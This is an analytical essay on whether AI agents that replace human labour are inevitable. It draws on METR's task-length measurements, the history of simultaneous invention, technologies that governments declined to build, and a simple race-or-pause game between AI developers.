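# Whether the future of AI agents is predetermined, and how to reason about scenarios that may never arrive

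## What it means to call the future of AI agents predetermined

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction. For example, an agent might find an invoice, check it against the order, pay it and file the receipt, where a chatbot would answer a question about it. People disagree about how much human work agents will take over, and some hold that no choice made now can change the answer. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that autonomous agents "that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that recruits engineers to hasten the creation of such agents.

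For the sentence to be true, machines would have to be capable, at least in principle, of everything that workers do. Somebody would need the money and the motive to build them, and would have to keep both under any laws, treaties and public mood that people might bring about. The research would also have to survive, or resume after, any war or collapse. The meaning of "created" matters too, because Barnett and colleagues define full automation as a state in which AI systems *can* replace human workers in virtually every job, whether or not they have done so. Finally, waiting could never refute the sentence, because it gives no date. If no such agents exist in 2040, or in 2090, a defender can still reply that they are on their way.

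### Causal determinism, convergence and fatalism

The word "predetermined" runs together three ideas that have little to do with one another.

Causal determinism is the view that every event has sufficient prior causes, so the exact state of the world at one moment and the laws of nature allow only one future. It applies to all events, not specifically to AI agents. If determinism is true and agents replace every worker in 2045, that outcome already had sufficient causes in 2026. If a treaty keeps the agents out instead, the same is true of the treaty. We therefore can't predict from determinism alone which of these will happen.

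Convergence is the idea that different choices lead to the same destination. Barnett and colleagues compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only slightly delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. A deterministic process need not converge. The equations in a weather model are deterministic, yet two runs whose starting temperatures differ only in a distant decimal place can, some weeks later, produce sunshine in one and a storm in the other. A process can also converge without being deterministic. Each atom in a lump of radioactive material decays at a random moment, as far as physicists can tell, but almost all of the atoms eventually decay.

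Fatalism is the idea that choices make no difference. In what ancient philosophers called the idle argument, a sick man who is fated to recover will do so whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not bother. The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate, had a good answer, preserved by Cicero: the man may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. If a decision is one of the causes of an outcome, the outcome still depends on it. Likewise, a government's decision about whether to regulate agents can settle what happens next, even if that decision has causes going back to the Big Bang.

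The stream is a slightly misleading picture because water runs downhill without anybody deciding anything, while agents appear only if investors fund them, engineers write them and customers pay for them. Any convergence on agents would therefore have to work through people's choices. Barnett and colleagues do lean towards fatalism when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", but the reasons they give, physical constraints and economic incentives, support convergence rather than fatalism.

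Technological determinism is a family of views that hold that technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society. It is different from causal determinism. According to the publisher's description of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally see them as social products, open to democratic control. A person can agree with those historians and still believe that every event has a cause.

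### Why a predictable outcome need not be inevitable

We can easily predict that nearly all drivers will stop at a certain red light tomorrow, even though any of them could drive on. The prediction is reliable because of what drivers want and fear, and it would fail if they wanted something else.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two ideas can be. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. Take someone whose credence that governments will agree on lasting restraint is 5%. She thinks that fully substituting agents would have a 20% chance of being built under such restraint and a 98% chance without it. (These numbers are illustrative.) Her credence that the agents will be built is then

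0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.941,

or about 94%. She can forecast the agents with great confidence. Yet by her own lights they are not inevitable, because there is a choice that would cut the chance to 20%. She merely doubts that anybody will make it. A forecast depends on the weighted average over the choices that people might make, while an inevitability claim depends on the *lowest* figure among them, and that figure has to be close to 100%.

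Barnett and colleagues do not distinguish what is likely from what is inevitable when they write that substituting AIs "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". If the competitive advantage is only likely, an argument that rests on it can show at most that the creation of such AIs is likely.

### Five questions inside one claim

A claim about "the future of AI agents" usually combines five questions: whether agents of a given kind will exist, when they will arrive, what form they will take, who will control them, and what effects they will have. The answer to one question may be fixed while the answer to another is still open.

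Barnett and colleagues treat the question of whether this future will arrive as settled, but they concede that people can delay it. The pauses in model training that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in August and September 2026 are a small example. This concession is more important than it seems. A fifteen-year delay doesn't change the eventual outcome, but it can determine whether a fifty-year-old translator is able to stay in her profession until she retires.

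*Form* includes whether firms buy one general agent or hundreds of narrow ones, and whether an agent acts alone or waits for a person to approve each payment. *Control* could lie with a few companies, with governments, or with the people who use the agents. Here too the essay leaves more open than its title suggests. It says the one real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it, which is a choice about timing and who goes first. On *effects*, the essay says the benefits of full automation will "likely" exceed the costs, which is an ordinary prediction.

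The five answers influence one another. If agents arrive late, legislators have longer to write rules about who may run them, and different owners will use the same agent for different things. So a person who accepts that agents are coming has accepted little about what life with them will be like.

### Forecasts, scenarios and claims of inevitability

People also make several kinds of statement about the future, and each kind fails in a different way. The table gives four forms of the sentence "AI agents will run the payroll", with illustrative probabilities.

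| Kind of statement | The sentence in that form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: a claim that something will happen by a stated date, with a stated or implied probability | By the end of 2030, most large firms will run payroll with AI agents and no clerks (40%). | The date passes and most large firms still employ payroll clerks. |
| Scenario: a detailed story of one possible future, offered without the claim that it will happen | In 2028 one payroll company stops checking its agents' work and halves its prices. By 2030 its rivals have dismissed their clerks. | A step in the story could not happen, or contradicts another step. |
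| Conditional forecast: a forecast that applies only if a stated condition holds | If no government restricts payroll agents, most large firms will run payroll without clerks by the end of 2030 (55%). | No government restricts them, the date passes and the clerks are still there. |
| Inevitability claim: a claim that an outcome will come about whatever people now choose | AI agents will take over payroll, whatever firms, governments and voters do. | People have some choice open to them that would keep clerks in the work for good. |

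In practice, writers mix these forms, sometimes within a paragraph, and careful writers make clear which one they are using. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post of November 2026, Zvi forecasts a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027. He adds a conditional forecast that he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". He expects a longer wait if laboratories or governments limit the pace. He also worries that some readers now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. None of these statements commits him to the view that such an AI is inevitable.

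A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one. If a forecaster gives the payroll forecast a 40% probability and the clerks still have their jobs in 2031, 40% may still have been right. We can check her calibration by comparing her stated probabilities with how often the claims came true, over many claims. Suppose she gave 70% to each of ten claims about agents. If seven came true, she was well calibrated at that level, and if only four did, she was probably overconfident, although ten claims are too few to be sure.

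A reader can also ask for a base rate, which is how often the same kind of event has happened in comparable cases. If people had confidently predicted fifty times that software would eliminate some occupation within ten years, and three of those predictions had come true, the base rate would be 6%. A forecaster who gave the fifty-first prediction a 60% chance might be right, but she would have to explain why this case is so different from the others.

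### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress in agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time that a skilled human needs for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this shape:

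p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For example, if k were 1, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success also varies across tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

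By the spring of 2026, this measure had reached its upper limit. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once an agent solves nearly all of them, its curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and small changes in the results can move that point a long way. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

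METR has since built longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough. If that pace held for a year, the task length would grow about tenfold, from some 40 hours to some 400. This forecast is conditional on the pace holding, which is quite a demanding condition.

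*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady progress in anything besides the time horizon.

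METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can automate all jobs. Its human times resemble those of a new hire who does not know the project. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, and a computer can score them automatically, which is not true of most paid work. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from a research organisation, Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own day-to-day work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

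Use of agents is growing very fast inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. OpenAI was measuring itself, and its staff are unusually well placed to make agents useful, so a bank or a hospital should not expect the same results.

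Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence against the benchmarks. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times outsiders, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The two sets of OpenAI figures are compatible, since an agent can complete nearly half of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon and still fail one in five of those that take her a quarter of an hour. An employer who wants to replace the researcher entirely needs the failure rate on those shorter tasks to be much lower.

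From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

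## Does technology follow one path?

No measurement of today's agents can settle whether machines will one day do every job, so Barnett and colleagues rest their case mainly on the history of technology. They do not number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. Physics and economics fix the order in which technologies appear, so humanity will develop roughly the same ones whatever it chooses.
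2. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, people can delay it but cannot forgo it.
3. A machine can, in principle, perform any task that a person performs.
4. Agents that replace workers will be far more competitive than tools that assist them, because a tool still needs a person to use it.
5. Therefore, somebody will build agents that fully replace human workers.

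Their advice to hasten this outcome takes a further premise, that full automation would do more good than harm.

The first premise, that technology develops in a fixed order, is stronger than the conclusion requires. Fully substituting agents could still arrive by an unfamiliar route, decades late and after a different series of inventions. Disproving the fixed order would therefore not disprove the conclusion, but it would show that people may have considerable influence over how and when these agents arrive.

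### The case for a fixed order

Some technologies have to come before others. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues add that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, and that the inventor's identity hardly matters.

People who think technology follows one path point first to simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both brought telephone designs to the patent office, so there would have been a telephone whichever arrived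 first. According to Barnett and colleagues, the office recorded Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, while Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, has Gray three hours ahead.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the dominant pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person needed explaining. He argued that many of those would have been multiples if the second scientist had not stopped work after hearing the news. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw other authors following the same line. Lemley applies the idea to patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that if patents are meant only for inventions that others in the field could not have made, the United States should issue very few.

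The second kind of evidence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around public plazas, a concept of zero, currency, a monarch, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. As a recent example, they estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

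Kelly agrees that technology has a direction of its own, but he thinks an idea becomes less inevitable as it gets more specific. In his view, the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's version of it was not. Historians have counted 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. The inventor Danny Hillis described the process to Kelly as a funnel, in which thousands of people think of using electricity for light, perhaps a thousand imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the details, ten build a bulb that works, and one persuades the world to adopt it.

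### How often inventors duplicate one another

Lists of simultaneous inventions show that two people can have the same idea, but they leave out the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy looks for studies that count both. One is a 1966 survey of scientists, which Kelly counts among his strongest evidence. More than 60% of the scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, a rival gets there first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, independent teams duplicated one another on 2.9% of proteins. Among American patents, official disputes over who invented first suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

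From such figures Clancy estimates what would happen if a scientist abandoned an idea. Suppose that each year somebody else has a constant chance q of publishing it. The chance that nobody has done so after n years is

(1 − q)^n.

With q between 2% and 3%, if we erased an ordinary paper from history, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody would replace it within 20 years.

Important ideas attract more people, which makes them more likely to be found. If the yearly chance of discovery, q, is 10%, the chance that an idea goes unfound for 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of human knowledge are fairly robust, but the details are not. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, finds support for this in about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described or attempted something that could plausibly have worked.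 In 72 cases, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Potter tried to exclude copies, but they were not always easy to identify. For example, Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, apparently only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's vulcanised rubber.

A list of famous inventions cannot include the ones that everybody missed, and this weakens an argument that Kelly takes from the psychologist Dean Simonton. Simonton sorted 1,546 inventions and discoveries by how many people had made each one independently. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare random events produce, and Kelly infers that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But in a Poisson distribution with mean m, a fraction e^(−m) of the ideas have no discoverer. If m = 1, for example, 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one and 26% have several.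 Among the ideas that somebody does find, 42% have several discoverers, which is close to the 38% of Potter's inventions with several successes or near-successes. So inventors could often duplicate each other's work and still miss more than a third of the ideas within their reach.

### Discovery in isolation

Hall and Héroult invented the same aluminium smelting process an ocean apart, but they had learned much the same chemistry. When two people start from the same knowledge and reach the same result, the next step was probably obvious given what they knew. We can't infer from their case whether people who started with different knowledge would have reached that result too. To find out, we need to compare communities that lost touch with one another or never had any contact.

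The First World War briefly separated scientists on opposing sides. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of scientists' citations to the other side's work fell 85% below its pre-war level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, an American, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

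Kelly gives an example from the Second World War that supports convergence. Seven teams worked in secrecy on nuclear reactors, and six independently found the four-factor formula, which helps physicists work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. However, all the teams started from the same pre-war physics and worked apart for only a few years. They also wrote the formula in different ways. Four of them largely ignored it as mere theory, and only one team built a bomb.

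Prehistoric peoples were separated for much longer. Hunters in the Americas and in the islands of Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun, used poisoned darts, and held it in the same odd way, with both hands close to the mouth. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 between the three regions, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they added the Americas, where people had made 22 of the innovations, the correlation was 0.85.

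These strong correlations overstate how closely technology follows one path. Troeng's list contains only things that all three regions invented, so a technology that one region never developed could not lower the correlations. Some of the order was also logically necessary, since people had to learn to make a blade before they could make an axe.

*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Barnett and colleagues, describes some cases that such a list leaves out. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs. He also mentions a Greek device from the second century BC that tracked the heavens. Nobody built anything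 of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century.

The toys are evidence for both sides. Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, which fits what Barnett and colleagues say about civilisations in general, but they did not put it to practical use. Kelly accepts this distinction between invention and use, and separates two senses of "inevitable" on his blog, The Technium. He argues that almost anything that can exist will exist at least once, because some tinkerer will eventually build a prototype, but that few of these things will come into wide use.

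In *No True Scotland*, Maas describes other premodern societies that took unusual routes. The people of Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, ran a complex, hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders made navigational charts out of sticks. A determinist might reply that these were not really technological civilisations, but Maas warns that this argument easily becomes circular. If a society must have writing, stone monuments and a standing army to count as a civilisation, then every civilisation will have them. The archaeological record has a similar bias, because stone outlasts wood. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

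### The reply that it all happens in the end

A determinist can accept all of these cases and reply that the exceptions may just have needed more time. Wheeled vehicles are common in Mexico City today, states govern almost all the world's land, and researchers have worked out how to make Roman concrete after the recipe was lost for nearly two millennia.

Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it. He makes the same complaint about the second premise, which covers only technologies with an overwhelming advantage. If determinists judge the advantage afterwards, they can dismiss any technology that people went without as unimportant.

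The complaint about the essay is fair, but a determinist could answer it by giving a date and saying in advance which technologies are decisive. The wheels of Mexico City are a harder problem, because the Spanish brought them. Once one society has carts and ships, others acquire them through trade or conquest. Modern societies are therefore alike largely because technologies spread between them, and we can't learn from that similarity what a second run of history would have produced.

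GPT-4 is also weak evidence, because it is only one example of a short gap between a discovery and its prerequisites. A fair count would include long gaps too. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 theory of heredity for 35 years, until three of them rediscovered it within a few years of one another. Kelly explains the delay by saying that Mendel had answered a question biologists were not yet asking. He may be right, but if the prerequisites of a discovery include people's readiness for it, then the claim that discoveries soon follow their prerequisites is close to a tautology.

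GPT-4 required more than computing power. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, though nobody can check that estimate.

### Strong path dependence, with limits

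Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, imagines replaying history from shortly after *Homo sapiens* appeared and asks how familiar the technology would look by 2022. The answer depends on path dependence, the degree to which early events and choices change where a process ends up. He argues that path dependence in technology is strong but limited.

He begins with small-scale replays of history, which differ noticeably. He then argues that people have seen only a small part of the range of possible technologies. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and the number of combinations grows very fast. 100 components make 4,950 pairs but more than 75 million sets of five. People have explored these combinations haphazardly. Of the options they find, a few get an early lead, often by luck, and the lead then reinforces itself. For example, a popular programming language attracts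 people who write useful software in it, and that software attracts more users.

A standard mathematical model, Pólya's urn, illustrates the last of these steps. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles, and the final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone who saw only one urn, after it had settled, might still think that its share of red was inevitable. We are in a similar position, because we can observe only one history. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, similarly argues that we have lost sight of the alternatives that once existed, so we assume that no other path led to the present.

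Clancy then argues that a vast space of possible technologies matters less if only a small part of it is useful. Biology may be like this. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. The laws of nature are also the same for everybody, and people can discover them from many starting points. One person who starts with lightning and another who starts with magnets may both end up studying electricity. Finally, inventors can look ahead, unlike evolution. An engineer can reject a hundred designs on paper without building any. In some models this ability keeps growth exponential even as the share of combinations that improve on existing technology shrinks.

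He concludes that people can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, while the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually. He presents this as a suspicion rather than a proven claim, but it fits the arithmetic of rediscovery, in which an idea can be very likely to appear eventually and still take a very long time. An idea with a constant 2% chance of appearing each year has a 33% chance of appearing within 20 years and a 98% chance within 200.

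### How competition narrows the path

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to explain why scholars of technology reach different conclusions. He separates technological determinism into claims about technology's autonomy and claims about its power to shape society. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, gives an example of technology shaping society: rice needs irrigation that a large group has to fund and control, while wheat suits a family farm. Someone could accept that crops shape villages this way and still think that villagers choose their crops.

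Constructivists, by contrast, hold that people's interests, beliefs and conflicts shape technology. Dafoe argues that both camps can be right under different conditions, most importantly at different scales. A historian who studies one railway company will find engineers arguing over the gauge and a director who wanted the line to pass his estate, but one who compares continents over two centuries will find railways nearly everywhere.

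Dafoe proposes a mechanism for the large-scale pattern, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. States and firms adopt technologies for many reasons, including fashion and error, and some of these choices happen to make them richer or stronger. Their rivals then have to adopt something equally effective or risk losing customers, territory or independence. After enough rounds of this, the choices that remain are the ones that help people compete, whether or not anybody wanted that result. For example, after American steam warships entered Edo Bay in 1853, the Japanese built railways, modern factories and a steam navy within a few decades.

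The mechanism works only where rivals exist and the technology makes a real difference to their rivalry. Where two designs are about equally useful, people can choose by taste. Dafoe therefore treats the mechanism as one case of a wider theory of selection, which can also include the social pressures that constructivists study.

The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas discusses, thought that capitalism exerts a kind of force field, so that we can say much more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If he is right, we can learn less about modern firms from Mesoamerican toys than it seems. Maas replies that premodern societies also innovated. He adds that historians still disagree about which earlier inventions the industrial revolution required, so nobody can dismiss the unusual routes as dead ends. These are good reasons to think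 that many routes were once open, but weaker reasons to think that many stay open once competition becomes intense, as it now is among AI companies.

However, competition does not tend to favour what is good for people, so it does not support the claim that full automation would be desirable. Laws and treaties can also change which technologies give an advantage.

### What convergence can settle about AI agents

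The evidence for convergence gives the most support to the claim that capable agents will exist. Clancy would expect the most duplication when an idea is abstract, its value is obvious and many well-funded teams are pursuing it, as is the case here. If one company gave up, others would carry on. The support is weaker for agents that can replace workers in virtually every job, because the evidence comes from successful inventions, all of which were possible. Many people also independently tried to build perpetual motion machines, which are impossible, so widespread effort shows only that an idea is attractive. The third premise, that a machine can do anything a worker does, therefore needs separate evidence.

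Convergence is of very little help in predicting when a breakthrough will happen. For illustration, if the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 10%, the chance that it has happened passes one half after about 7 years. If the yearly chance is 2%, this takes about 34 years. Both rates make a breakthrough nearly certain in the long run, but the difference matters to a young person choosing a career.

The form that agents take is likely to be even more open. A system that waits for a person to approve each payment and one that pays on its own are both AI agents, just as Edison's bulb and its 23 predecessors were all light bulbs. If one form turns out to be much cheaper or more capable, competition may well select it. If the two are close, an early lead could decide which one becomes standard.

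Control of the telephone depended on even smaller things. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's design and fought Bell Telephone in a legal dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Somebody was almost certain to invent the telephone, but nobody could have predicted from this which company would own it. Similarly, six teams found the four-factor formula, but only one country had the bomb at first.

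*Water Above the Ocean* compares how countries left the British Empire. It argues that the empire was bound to break up because it cost too much to run from a small island, but the effects differed between countries. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully. In India, independence came with violence that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

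## Can AI agents be refused, delayed or redirected?

Even if somebody is bound to think of a technology, people can still decide not to build it. Barnett and colleagues argue that such a decision can't last when building the technology brings as great an advantage as they expect from AI agents. Governments have clearly held some technologies back, so Barnett and colleagues need a rule for deciding which of those cases count against their claim.

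### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily forgo a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they could still heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric power. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. If AI agents are equally hard to replace, we should expect people to build them despite similar efforts.

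Barnett and colleagues also describe restrictions that failed. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode private messages. That effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that a country would wait decades or even centuries for any competitive benefit from it. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, so it may be too early to say that people have refused it.

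Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI. One programmer can write encryption software and anybody can copy it, whereas training a leading AI model takes huge data centres of specialised chips. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. However, Bostrom's claim that no ban could be watertight was mainly about technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Nielsen notes that one company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that the United States has used that position to restrict sales to China. He thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. A finished model, however, is a file that a thief can copy, so governments have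 more power over a model's training than over its spread.

Nielsen also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. He thinks opponents of nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If those reactors had no large commercial advantage, as a defender of the test could argue, that was partly because people opposed them. If opposition can remove an advantage, a technology with an overwhelming advantage today could lose it if voters and legislators act against it.

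### What people have declined to build

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Maas suspects there are more such cases, because people remember the weapons that exist better than those that were never built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked.

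Not every abandoned project is a refusal, however. Sometimes the technology would not have paid, and sometimes people only adopted it late.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can refuse a technology. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. This is a problem for the substitutes test, because nuclear weapons are the main example Barnett and colleagues give of a technology with no substitute. They could reply that an ally's nuclear protection is a substitute of sorts, or that nine countries have the weapons anyway. Restraint by most governments can keep a technology rare, but a prediction that it will be created comes true if anyone builds it.

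Nuclear-powered aircraft look more like a project that was not worth the money. Maas attributes their cancellation to cost and worries about risk. An air force could have used an aircraft that flew for days without refuelling, but the crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor. Missiles could also reach the same targets, so the substitutes test works well for this case.

Maas describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who had little to fear from foreign armies for most of their rule, banned firearms in Japan for 250 years. The ban ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

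It is too early to tell whether people have refused human cloning for good or are waiting until it becomes more useful, because we would expect one generation without clones in either case.

Some of the explanations in Maas's list are also disputable. He says that early electric cars lost out in the United States because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation seems to be that the batteries of the time stored very little energy for their weight, although the resulting short range may have shaped what buyers thought of electric cars.

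Maas's cases show that governments and companies have often held back from technologies that looked strategically valuable. None is a clear example of everybody permanently refusing a technology that was feasible, hugely profitable and irreplaceable. Maas expects AI to be harder to restrain than most of his cases. People found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of work before they produced anything useful, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. By contrast, several companies are developing AI, and they can sell each model while working on the next.

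### When racing pays

People who think no AI company can stop usually point out that there are several of them. A simple game shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

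If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies, whose leaders increasingly think that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

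Now suppose that a developer who races alone has a 15% chance of an accident that would reduce its payoff by 10. The expected loss is 1.5, so the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5. With the other payoffs unchanged, A does better to pause if B pauses (3 against 2.5) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Both pausing and both racing are now equilibria, meaning that neither developer would do better by changing its choice alone. Each developer is willing to pause but needs assurance that the other will too.

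We can work out how much assurance A needs. If A's credence that B will pause is p, its expected payoffs are

pausing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p.

Developer A does better by pausing when p, the chance that its rivals also pause, is above two thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more developers. If A needs five rivals to pause, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five pause is 0.9^5, or about 59%. This is below two thirds, so A races.

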